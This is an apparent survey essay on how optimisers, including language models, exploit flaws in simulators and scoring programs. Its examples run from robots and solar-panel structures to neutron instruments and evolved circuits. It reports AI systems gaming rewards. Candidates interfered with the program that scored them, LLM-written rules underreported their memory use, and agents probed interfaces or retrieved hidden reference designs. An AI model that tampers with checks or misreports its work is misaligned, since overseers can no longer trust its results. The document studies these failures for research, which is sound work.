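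The training method may have helped as well. The original policies turn random noise into movements. Yin and colleagues left them unchanged and trained a small network to choose the noise, so the robot could make only movements that the original policy could already produce. Amigo and colleagues' humanoid learned from scratch with no such restriction, and its exploits needed seven rounds of repair. The tasks and models differed too much to show that the restriction made the difference, but the comparison fits Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that staying close to a working policy limits reward hacking.

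The length of training matters too. Yin and colleagues found that a policy could improve on the real robot at first and then get worse as it specialised in the model's errors, while its simulated score kept rising. They recommend stopping training early, based on real trials. A policy that exploits the model and still transfers well may simply have been tested before the decline.

### Separating harmless exploits from harmful ones

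The definition that Bhamidipaty and colleagues use requires two policies to rank one way in the model and the opposite way on the robot. By that definition, a policy that beats its predecessor in both places reveals no fault, even if part of its simulated score comes from a teleporting box. To find out whether the teleporting did harm, researchers would need to know how the policy would have turned out without it.

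An experiment could provide that comparison:

1. Train several policies from the same starting point inside one fixed model, and save copies at regular intervals.
2. Take simulated rollouts that earned a reward and repeat their actions on the real robot from the same starting arrangement, several times each. Mark the segments where the model shows progress and the robot makes none.
3. Train a twin of each policy for the same length of time, but give it no reward for the marked segments. New exploits will appear as the twin learns, so this marking has to continue during training.
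4. Run both policies on the robot, and have someone score the attempts without knowing which policy made them.

If the twin succeeds more often, the exploit was harmful. If the two do equally well, it was harmless. If the twin does worse, the policy was learning something useful from the marked segments despite the false predictions. The researchers should also count how often the real robot enters situations that trigger the exploiting movement. If Yin and colleagues' explanation is right, it will rarely do so when the exploit is harmless.

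Researchers would need to run far more trials than in the existing studies. Yin and colleagues ran 20 per saved policy, which gives a standard error of 11 percentage points on a success rate of 60%. Reliably distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 360 trials per policy, or six hours of robot time at a minute each. Researchers could save robot time by first trying the method with a physics engine in place of the robot, as in the LIBERO tests. They could then also vary how far each policy may depart from its starting behaviour, to see whether exploits that are harmless under a tight limit become harmful under a looser one.

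## What happens when the optimiser is a language model

The evolutionary algorithm behind Sims's twitching swimmers had no information about water except the scores it received. A language model has learned a lot of physics from its training text, including that a panel with nothing under it will fall, so it might exploit simulators less than older optimisers do. But it can also read a simulator's source code and write programs that interfere with the scoring, which might have the opposite effect.

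### Solar panels without supports

Flat rooftop panels waste much of the morning and evening light. At 7 a.m. on the summer solstice in Boston, the sun is about 20 degrees above the horizon, and a horizontal panel catches about a third of the direct light it would if it faced the sun. In 2012 Bernardi and colleagues calculated that three-dimensional structures, such as an open cube lined with solar cells, could collect several times more energy from the same patch of roof. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used a language model to look for better shapes.

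Each candidate in the search is a short program that outputs the corners of a set of triangular panels. The language model reads an existing program and its performance results, then writes a modified version. The versions form a tree, and the search extends the promising branches.

The score is the energy a structure would collect on 21 June in Boston. The simulator, a corrected version of the 2012 group's code, repeats four steps for every six minutes of daylight.

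1. Calculate the direction of the sun.
2. Divide each panel into small cells, and trace a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun to see whether another panel is in the way.
3. Calculate the power from the cells in sunlight.
4. Follow the reflected light for one bounce, in case another panel absorbs it.

For an unshaded panel, the power is

P = T(θ) × I × cos θ × A × 0.12

where θ is the angle between the sunlight and a line perpendicular to the panel, T(θ) is the share of light that passes through the cover, I is the intensity of direct sunlight, A is the panel's area and 0.12 is the efficiency of the cells. At first, nothing in the score depended on what held the panels up.

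The first search found designs that collected about four times as much energy as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air, letting light pass underneath to the panels below. Google's coding agent, Antigravity, identified the problem and proposed a new check. It starts with the triangles that touch the ground, adds every triangle that shares a corner with one of them, and repeats until it can add no more. Any triangle left over incurs a heavy penalty. This check is also a rough model of a structure, because a large panel attached at a single corner would pass, much like the squares that met at their corners in topology optimisation.

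The next search also produced very high scores, with slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The ray tracer checks for obstacles using numbers of limited precision, and when the gaps were this small it missed the panel in between. Light passed through solid material, so several layers could collect the same sunlight. The researchers penalised overlapping panels. They also enforced the limits of the permitted space, because some designs had avoided shadows by placing panels outside it.

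After these repairs, the best design was a cavity open to the south with a dividing wall down the middle. It collected 2,330.5 milliwatt-hours in a day, 2.9% more than the 2,265.3 collected by the open cube with the same area of panels. A flat panel collected 1,012.3. Both three-dimensional results come from the repaired simulator, so a remaining error of a few per cent could account for the whole gain. The ratios are more reliable than the absolute energy figures, because the paper describes a space 20 metres across but its energy figures fit a model only about 3.5 centimetres across.

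Antigravity and the human expert running the search decided together which designs violated the laws of physics. Floating panels and a fourfold gain are easy to notice, but an exploit that produced a 3% gain in a normal-looking structure would have been much harder to catch. The score also still left out most of what matters to someone installing the structure on a roof.

### Why knowing physics was not enough

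The language model only proposed designs, and the search selected which ones to build on. As with the rare bug among the simulated robots, one exploit is enough to influence later designs. If 1 proposal in 100 contained an exploit, a search of 200 candidates, the size of two of the later searches, would have an 87% chance of including at least one, and its high score would make it the starting point for more proposals. The model's knowledge of physics would prevent this only if it made exploits extremely rare.

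Brenner and colleagues told the model to keep its panels inside a box, but report no search in which they also told it that the structure had to stand up. That instruction might have prevented the first exploit. It probably would have done less to prevent the second, since a model could propose thin, closely spaced panels for sensible reasons and exploit the ray tracer's failure to detect them by accident.

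Dharna and colleagues argue that models trained on large amounts of human data can "supercharge" old failures. Two of their cases, both from video games, suggest that prior knowledge can make such failures more or less likely. In Minecraft, an agent pretrained on human play learned to collect rewards for tools without making them, by exploiting an inventory glitch. A version pretrained only on the opening minutes of human games did not exploit the glitch. The researchers think this version already had a strong tendency to make tools properly, and real tools led to larger rewards later.

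In NetHack, researchers used a language model's judgements of progress to reward an agent meant to find a character called the Oracle, deep in a dungeon. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, mostly without leaving the first level. It ate a mould that causes hallucinations, so nearby monsters appeared to change at random until one looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored more effectively. Prior knowledge may therefore make the intended solution easier to find, but it may also do harm by leading the search into parts of a simulator that weaker optimisers never reached.

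### Testing the task before the model

In *NeutronGym*, Ding and Do (2026) looked for shortcuts in their own tasks before trusting any model's results. In their environment, language models design the instruments that shape a neutron beam used to study materials, and McStas, a widely used simulator, traces neutrons through each design. A program grades the result in four steps, with no language model as a judge.

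| Level | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every setting is present and within its limits, and the geometry meets the task's requirements |
| 2 | A short simulation runs to the end |
| 3 | A full simulation sends enough neutrons to the detector |
| 4 | The beam meets the scientific target |

Each of the first three levels earns 0.25 points. A design that passes all three has a reward of

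0.75 + 0.25 × min(r, 2)

where r measures how well the beam meets its target and must be above 1 for a pass. This caps the reward at 1.25. In tasks that reward a more intense beam, level 3 also rejects anything more than 10% above a limit that Ding and Do derive from a conservation law. This check can catch an impossible result without anyone having to foresee how a design might produce it.

They found nine faults in their rewards and tasks. In one task, a beam passes through two pinholes and hits a sample, and the score counts the neutrons that the sample scatters onto a detector. A small shield, the beamstop, blocks the neutrons that go straight through. With the pinholes as wide as possible, the beam spilled around the shield and the detector counted it as signal. This setting passed 8 of 25 test cases, one of them with 11,992 times the target intensity. The physics was reasonable, since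 a real beam can also leak around a shield, but the score treated the leak as a success. A conventional search had found the same leak, and 22 of the 35 best designs it had stored relied on it.

Ding and Do then required every task to survive three attempts to pass it without a model:

- submitting one fixed design for every case
- following a simple rule that takes numbers from the instructions
- submitting the solution to each case as an answer to all the others.

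They reject a task if a simple copying rule works, or if they cannot be 95% confident that the best fixed design passes fewer than 20% of cases. They also check whether a trained model's successful designs are suspiciously alike. Four of their own task designs failed these checks.

| Task design | Why it failed | Share of cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron guide, first version | The targets were so easy that untrained models met them | 80–93% |
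| Neutron guide, repaired | A rule could copy two limits printed in the instructions | 96.3% |
| Pinhole instrument | A rule could work out an answer from the instructions | 56% |
| Curved guide, first version | Any design that let the whole beam through would pass | 24.7% |

Reinforcement learning raised a small language model's success on the repaired guide from 18.0% to 98.7%, but the copying rule did almost as well. The curved guide had passed all the formal tests because no single design solved many cases. Ding and Do found the fault by examining the designs that passed, and they acknowledge that they have no general test for shortcuts that rely on a whole class of designs rather than a single one.

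A replacement task took its targets from a hidden design. On this task, the same small model's score rose from 11.3% to 76.7%, and leading models without special training solved 98–99% of the cases they attempted. The best fixed design solved only 4%, so these scores are much better evidence of skill.

NeutronGym shows that a conventional search can exploit a simulator without a language model, though it does not compare how often different optimisers do so. It also shows a shortcut that depends on file access. In 4 of 7 early trials, a language model that was supposed to recreate a published instrument used permitted tools to retrieve the design from the simulator's example files. Ding and Do disabled those tools and checked every transcript, and no model retrieved a reference design in the final tests.

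### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward function that another optimiser maximises. In *Eureka* (2023), the model receives a description of a task and the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions. A robot trains with each one, and a separate measure of success, called the fitness function, picks the best. The model then receives a summary of how training went and writes new versions. The aim is to find

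R* = the R that maximises E[F(A(R))]

where A(R) is the policy that training produces with reward R, and F is the fitness function. This arrangement contains two optimisers. Reinforcement learning can exploit errors in R, and the search over rewards can favour any R whose policy exploits errors in F.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments. But success in a simulator did not guarantee safe or useful behaviour elsewhere. When *DrEureka* (2024) applied Eureka's method to a four-legged robot, without a safety instruction or randomized physics, the resulting policy did not walk on the real machine.

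DrEureka asked the language model for safe behaviour as well as speed, then had it choose the ranges for domain randomization. Its best policy reached 1.83 metres per second on the real robot, compared with 1.32 for a setup designed by people. DrEureka normally tests in the simulator how far each physical parameter can vary before an initial policy fails, and gives the language model those limits. Without them, 15 of 16 sets of ranges led to jerky or unsafe movement.

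*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods of this kind using a newer language model, Claude Opus 5, to write the rewards. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained robots and rated how well each completed its task and how natural its movement looked. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. The raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural, with limbs flailing wildly.

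The benchmark's reward was partly at fault. The researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable scores. The nine show that a search can satisfy a faulty measure even when a capable language model writes the rewards. They do not show that high-scoring policies moved worse than the rest, because nearly all the humanoid policies received the lowest rating for naturalness, whatever their score.

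A more worrying case came from a simulated care robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A recording does not show how hard a robot is pressing, and on these care tasks the raters' judgements of success correlated only weakly with the benchmark (0.36, compared with 0.78 on simpler tasks such as pressing buttons and opening drawers). An AI model that judges recordings would probably have the same difficulty. A simulator can calculate the force exactly, but the force affects the score only if someone includes it.

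*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that stronger language models will widen the gap between high scores and natural behaviour unless designers include naturalness in the objective. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not vary the language model, and both raters were among its authors.

### The scoring program is part of the environment

A language model that submits programs may be able to do something close to rewriting the code that scores them. An evolved gait can't rewrite the code that measures distance, though it can exploit the simulated floor. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes programs for mathematical problems, and another program runs and scores them. It produced the largest improvement in 20 years on one long-studied problem. Dharna and colleagues also report that some candidates gained points by interfering with the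 program that ran and checked them. One of the researchers thinks searches of this kind are particularly prone to reward hacking because the candidates are code that a computer has to execute.

The same arrangement is now common. In AlphaEvolve, a later system described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies the scoring program, so the security of that program depends on someone who may have been thinking only about the mathematics. This concern also applies to a physics simulation when the submitted program runs alongside the engine. Even if the engine's equations were perfect, the submitted program could earn a false score by changing a result after the engine calculated it.

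A program can also get an inflated score without interfering with the scorer, if the scorer relies on information the program provides. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a language model writing rules for a simulated cache, the fast memory that holds data likely to be needed again soon. Each rule had to report how much extra memory it used for its own records, and the model's rules consistently reported too little. After fifty rounds, the best rules appeared to beat a standard method by 3–5.1%, partly because of this underreporting. Measuring each rule's memory use directly would have prevented this.

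Some agents look for the answer in the software around a simulator instead of studying what it simulates. In *CausalGame* (2026), agents were supposed to run experiments to work out how a simulated system behaved, but the strongest coding agent in the test often probed the simulator's interface. In one session it worked out that conditions were going to change from the name of a data field rather than from experiments. The researchers then hid the name and cut off access to the administrative functions.

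Language models can also help find weaknesses before anyone relies on a simulator. Li and colleagues describe a project in which coding agents built 25 robot simulations and another agent tried to break them using only actions the robot was allowed to take. That agent found a real defect in about three quarters of them. In a fish-filleting task, a model tried to earn the reward by putting the whole uncut fish in a pan. This would have worked if the scorer had checked only for the part that belonged there, but it checked the state of the fish and gave no reward.

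#### How often current models try it

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models on 26 long engineering tasks and checked all 2,912 attempts for cheating. In only 38 attempts, or 1.3%, did the model try to gain points without doing the intended work, and tampering with the scoring program never raised a score. The cheating was not limited to weak models, as Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked eighth, had the highest rate at 5.3%.

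These rates come from an unusually well-defended benchmark. The scoring program ran on a separate system, and before accepting each task, the researchers tested it by telling agents to maximise the score without doing the work, sometimes with access to the scoring code. In one task, agents designed an electric aircraft, which a private simulator then scored in 34 hidden flight conditions. The agents could run bench tests and a few practice flights, but not the private simulator. Without repeated scores from that simulator, an agent has little chance of finding a flaw in it by trial and error.

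The models still scored an average of 18 points higher on the provided cases than on hidden ones, across the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could compare the two. When asked to forecast the difference, the models predicted only 5.5 points. One model asked to make a programming language run faster had mainly sped up the practice programs. These results resemble the airfoils that had low drag only at the conditions their designers sampled. Counting only attempts to cheat would miss this problem, because it involves no tampering.

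### Comparing older and newer optimisers

None of these studies gives an older optimiser and a language model the same faulty simulator and counts how often each one exploits it. The solar simulator would be a good place to start, because it has versions from before and after the repairs. Each optimiser would search in the original version, and researchers would then score its winning design x in both:

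exploited score = S_original(x) − S_repaired(x)

An experiment could compare an evolutionary algorithm that changes the panels' coordinates directly with language models of different ages that write programs to generate them. Only some of the language models would be able to read the simulator's code. Half of each group would also be told that the structure must be possible to build, which would show whether models use their knowledge of physics when asked. A large difference between a design's scores with and without the simulator's known faults would mean that the design depended on one of them.

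The comparison would have to give each method a fair budget. In NeutronGym, a conventional search solved 13.3% of cases with as many simulator runs as the small language model was allowed, and 73.7% with three times as many. Language models also use computing power to write each design. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for counting the text they process, and finds that asking a model for many independent answers often works as well as an evolutionary search with a fraction of the computation. The comparison should therefore include a model that writes each design independently, without seeing any scores. Its designs would show how often the model proposes exploits without feedback, and the difference from the full search would show how much seeing the scores increases that rate.

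If knowledge of physics reduces exploitation, language models should propose fewer exploits than evolution does, and the scores of their winning solutions should fall less in the repaired simulator. If access to the code is the main danger, models that can read it should exploit the simulator more than those that cannot. If selection matters most, all the optimisers should end up with exploits once the searches are large enough. It would take about 60 searches per optimiser to reliably distinguish between 10% and 30% of winning solutions being exploits.

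The repaired simulator would reveal only faults somebody has already found. Researchers would also need to examine the winning structures without knowing which optimiser produced them, and test them in a different ray tracer. If the structures are only a few centimetres across, researchers could also build the best ones and test them in sunlight.

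## Whether success in simulation predicts success on hardware

Testing the solar structures in a different ray tracer or in real sunlight would show whether they work outside the simulator used to design them. Roboticists often make this kind of check, and many summarise it in one number that measures how closely simulated scores follow real ones across a set of policies. The number can be close to perfect when nobody has optimised the policies against the simulator, but it is much weaker evidence about policies optimised that way.

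### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, studied robots that have to find their way through a room. An agent receives camera images and the coordinates of a goal, and succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. They trained nine agents in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces that a public competition had used that year. They then arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory in three different ways, scanned the room each time and loaded the scans into Habitat. Every agent attempted the same 15 routes three times in simulation and three times on a small wheeled robot. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

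They scored the agents by success rate and by a measure called SPL, which also rewards short routes. A successful run earns the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled, and a failed run earns 0. To compare the two settings, they defined the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient, or SRCC. If agent i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all agents, then

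SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² )

This is the Pearson correlation. It equals 1 if the agents' scores lie on a rising straight line, and is near 0 if simulated scores have no linear relation to real ones.

With the competition's settings, the SRCC for success was only 0.18. All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games, because this makes control smoother for human players. Agents learned to push into obstacles and slide around them, which the physical robot could not do because it stopped whenever it bumped into something. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line, even if the line passed through a wall, so a route could be measured as shorter than the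 shortest real one.

The researchers then tried 22 versions of the simulator, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best version had no sliding and no movement error.

| Habitat settings | SRCC for SPL | SRCC for success | Pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.603 | 0.18 | 9 of 36 |
| Best of 22 versions | 0.875 | 0.844 | 5 of 36 |

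Turning sliding off brought the simulated scores of two agents very close to their scores on the real robot. With sliding on, an agent with a colour camera beat one with a depth camera in simulation, with an SPL of 0.69 against 0.64. On the real robot, the colour-camera agent scored 0.44 and the depth-camera agent scored 0.59. With sliding off, their simulated scores were 0.42 and 0.58.

In Kadian and colleagues' tests, the three agents trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the real robot, and the six trained without it averaged 0.55. These results are less dramatic than their statement that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. The results don't show that sliding helped, because the groups also trained with different amounts of movement error. Allowing sliding in the test raised the simulated SPL of both groups, by an average of 0.20 for agents trained with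 it and 0.13 for those trained without it. Much of the inflation therefore came from the simulator allowing sliding, and only part of it from agents having learned to exploit it.

Nine agents are also a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.4 to 0.97. The researchers chose the best settings using the same nine agents on which they reported the improvement.

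### Simulation optimisation bias

Choosing settings by their score on a small sample tends to make the winner look too good, and the same thing happens to a policy that trains on a limited number of simulated worlds. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. In domain randomization, the designer would like to maximise V(π), the average value of policy π over every world the simulator could draw. In practice, training maximises V̂ₙ(π), the average over n worlds that it did draw. The bias is

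E[ max over π of V̂ₙ(π) ] − max over π of V(π)

and it is never negative. On any sample, the winning policy scores at least as high as the policy that is truly best, and the truly best policy's score is right on average. The winner's average score therefore can't be lower than the best true value.

In the earlier example, a robot scores 3 for running on a good floor, 0 for running on a slippery one and 2 for walking on either, and 40% of floors are slippery. If training uses a single floor, there is a 60% chance that the floor is good and running wins with a score of 3. Otherwise walking wins with 2. The winning score in training is therefore 2.6 on average, although no policy averages more than 2 across all floors. With two training floors the average winning score is 2.36, and with ten it is 2.10.

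Nobody can calculate the bias directly for a real task, because that would require knowing the best policy over all possible worlds. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how much worse a finished policy, the candidate, performs than the best one.

1. Train the candidate on one set of simulated worlds.
2. Draw several fresh sets of worlds and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
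3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the worlds that the reference trained on, with the same starting positions and noise.
4. Average the reference policies' advantage, and use resampling to find an upper limit on it with a chosen level of confidence.
5. If the limit is too high, train a new candidate on more worlds and repeat.

Each reference policy is tested in the worlds it was trained on, so this comparison tends to overestimate the candidate's loss. In theory, the average estimate equals the true loss plus the bias. Neither can be negative, so a small estimate means both are small. This holds only if training finds the best reference policy for each set of worlds. Reinforcement learning often fails to do so, and some reference policies did worse than the candidate even in the worlds they were trained on.

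Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two machines, one balancing a ball on a plate and the other a pole on a moving cart. Policies trained on a single simulated world failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole, while those trained on many worlds usually worked. But the estimate assumes that the real machine resembles one of the worlds the simulator can generate, which the researchers admit nobody can guarantee. Every policy did worse than expected on the cart, and the researchers suspect a badly worn plastic gear that the simulator did not model. Using more simulated worlds would have reduced the bias, but none of those worlds would have included the worn gear.

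### Correlations close to 1

Learned world models now produce much higher correlations than Habitat did. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a video model at NVIDIA on about 44,000 hours of first-person video of people, then adapted it to particular robots. In one test, a robot had to put fruit into a bag. The researchers ran versions of one policy, saved at different points in training, in 20 real scenes for about 80 seconds each, and simulated each scene from the same first image. People counted the fruit in the bag in the real and predicted videos. The correlation between real and simulated success was 0.995. The paper's text does not give the number of saved versions.

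Later work reports similar figures, including *RoboWorld* (2026), *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), *ProWorld* (2026) and a successor to WoVR from Jiang and colleagues.

| Work | What it compared | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Saved versions of one policy on one task | 0.995 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 policies | 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.983 |
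| Jiang and colleagues | 2 policies on each of 3 tasks | 0.97 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 combinations of policy and task | 0.95 |

Not every learned model does this well. On the same 12 combinations, two models compared with ProWorld reached only 0.33 and 0.67. Hand-written simulators can also do well. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, and *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general manipulation but 0.74 across all its tasks.

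Simulated success rates can correlate strongly with real ones and still be wrong, because adding 20 percentage points to every simulated score would not change the correlation. Gao and colleagues found that success rates in their model were often too high because the model had trouble producing subtle failures. According to the line that best fits ProWorld's results, a policy that always fails in reality would succeed 10.5% of the time in simulation. Before its developers added recordings of failures to the training data, that figure was 18.4%, even though the correlation was already 0.93. *WorldFailBench* (2026) describes a model that kept predicting high success after someone moved a basket, even though the policy's success rate in the reference environment had collapsed.

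### What optimisation does to a correlation

Almost none of these policies had been trained in the model used to evaluate them. Gao and colleagues' policy was trained on a fruit-packing data set, and two of the other studies took their policies from RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on real robots. Jiang and colleagues measured their correlation before starting reinforcement learning in the model. The figures therefore show that the models can evaluate policies that were not trained in them. This is still useful, since testing eight policies in RoboWorld takes about 100 hours on one graphics processor and requires no robot.

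Optimisation can weaken the correlation by making the candidates more alike. Suppose the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the model's errors in predicting those rates have a standard deviation of 2. The correlation is 0.995. If a team uses the same model to choose among well-trained policies whose real success rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation falls to 0.71, even though the model is as accurate as before. Versions of a policy saved throughout its training probably differ a lot, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

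An optimiser can also produce a policy unlike any in the original comparison. For example, a simulator might perfectly predict the real success rates of 90 ordinary policies, ten at each rate from 10% to 90% in steps of 10. If one more policy exploits the simulator and succeeds 95% of the time in simulation but 10% of the time on the robot, the correlation across all 91 policies is still 0.94. But an optimiser that picks the policy with the highest simulated score will pick that one, which is one of the worst on the robot.

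In Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment, simulated and real survival times had a correlation of −0.91 across five controllers trained inside a learned model. Each controller had its own temperature setting, so the simulated scores did not all come from exactly the same simulator, but the controller with the highest simulated score had the shortest survival time in the real game.

Milder optimisation may do no harm. In another experiment by Gao and colleagues, five saved versions of a policy each proposed a movement, the model predicted the results, and the robot carried out the proposal that a separate network rated best. On real fruit-packing scenes, this nearly doubled the success rate compared with picking a proposal at random. However, a search over five sensible proposals has little chance of finding a strange one, and *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) found no statistically established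 gain from a similar method, even after its developers made the model better at predicting failures.

The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends judging a learned environment partly by whether it avoids hallucinations that a policy can exploit during training. One way to test this would be to save policies at intervals as they train inside the model, run each on the robot, and report how the correlation between success in the model and success on the robot changes. If the correlation fell from 0.995 before training to 0.5 afterwards, for example, reporting both figures would be far more informative than reporting only the first.

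### Testing in a second physics engine

Real trials are slow, so a team may first test a policy in another physics engine. They rebuild the robot and its surroundings there, match settings such as friction, and run the policy without further training. If the policy's score depended on a peculiarity of the original engine, it should drop. For example, a policy that relied on PhysX throwing the can out of the basket would usually fail in MuJoCo with its default settings.

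When a policy scores lower in a second engine, the drop doesn't show which engine is right. Even a sound policy may do worse in a new engine, so engineers would need to try a range of settings in both before calling the policy's behavior an exploit.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems, because engines share many errors. Kadian and colleagues note that several other navigation simulators also let agents slide along walls, two of them by default. An agent that had learned to slide in Habitat could have passed a test in any of those simulators. Engines can also share code. Newton, for example, lets users select MuJoCo's collision detection. And engineers usually give both engines the same description of the robot. If motors respond instantly and arms never break in that description, both simulations will allow a throw that the real arm can't make.

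The new engine uses the same reward formula, so the robot that flipped the red block over would earn its reward in any engine that simulates blocks correctly.

Like Kumar and Garrabrant's audits, the test loses value with repeated use, because retraining a policy until it passes favours any version that exploits an error the engines share.

### Circuits evolved on real components

Testing on hardware removes the simulator's errors, and some researchers have run the whole search on hardware. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to design circuits on a chip with reconfigurable cells. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 cells in a corner of the chip and no clock. This is difficult because a signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond.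 The program loaded every candidate onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones and measured its output. After two to three weeks and about 5,000 generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones perfectly.

Only 32 of the circuit's cells mattered, and some of those had no connecting path to the output. When Thompson fixed one of them at a constant value, the circuit performed much worse. These cells may have influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, effects that designers of digital circuits normally try to exclude.

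The circuit did distinguish the tones, so this was not specification gaming. But its perfect score depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. The circuit worked over the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during evolution, and made errors when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance there. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, which would amount to domain randomization with real hardware.

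Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a search that exploited its objective as well as its surroundings. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, at 25 kHz. The available parts were ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, without the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's timing. Each circuit's score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

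where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_target is 25 kHz and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards steadiness. At 60 Hz or below, only a counted, so that the hum of the mains supply would not pass for oscillation. Layzell had included a because evolution got nowhere without some reward for producing any signal at all, even noise.

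Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had become radio receivers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from computers in the same laboratory. These signals were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds in which the scoring program took its 20 measurements.

The physics was real, so a better simulator could not have prevented this. The score rewarded any strong signal that was steady for 2 milliseconds, whatever its source. Longer measurements would probably have ruled out these particular radios, and a shielded room might have too. Dharna and colleagues conclude that exploits are even harder to predict in the real world than in a simulator, because anything that can affect the score becomes part of the environment.

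Some of Layzell's earlier circuits in the same laboratory worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The researchers discovered the radios when they viewed the output on an oscilloscope and saw the frequency jumping around. The scoring period had been too short to register this.

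## Quantities the simulator leaves out and how they are harmed

Layzell's scoring program ignored everything outside a 2-millisecond window. Every objective defined in a simulator leaves something out, and many of these omissions do no harm. Half Cheetah, for example, doesn't model the sound of its feet, and few users would want it to. The omissions that matter lead to side effects, which are changes to something people care about that the objective neither rewards nor penalises. Optimisation might leave an omitted quantity roughly unchanged or push it steadily towards a bad value.

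### A two-part example

Suppose a design has two good qualities, a and b, that share a fixed budget, so a + b = 10. The design's true value is √a + √b, so an extra unit of either quality adds more value when there is less of it. The simulator scores only a, and the optimiser starts from a = 3.

| a (the simulator's score) | b (left out) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
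| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Leaving out b is harmless at first. The design starts with too little a, so moving budget from b to a raises the true value until a and b are equal. After that the true value falls, and beyond a = 7 the design is worse than the one the optimiser started with. The score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect when the true value starts to fall. Engineers who tested the design at a = 5 would find a real improvement, and might reasonably conclude that they did not need to model b.

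### A theorem about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case. In its model, the world has several attributes, and a person prefers more of each. A robot receives a score that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others. Increasing any attribute uses up some of a limited resource that they all share. The robot eventually pushes its score as high as that resource allows.

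Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource on an attribute that is scored, so the state would not be final.

The loss may be tolerable even when an attribute reaches its minimum. In the example, b ends at 0 and the design loses 28% of its starting value. The second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, the condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. When it holds, optimisation eventually pushes the person's value below any given level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. When it fails, a robot can maximise at least one incomplete score without permanently lowering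 the person's value.

This danger is not visible with square roots, because b cannot go below 0. Suppose instead that each quality x contributes 1 − e⁻ˣ, which levels off as x grows but falls faster and faster as x drops below 0. A negative b could represent accumulated damage. At a = b = 5, the total is 1.99. If b can fall to −5, the optimiser ends at a = 15 and the total is about −146. If b can fall to −10, the total is about −22,000.

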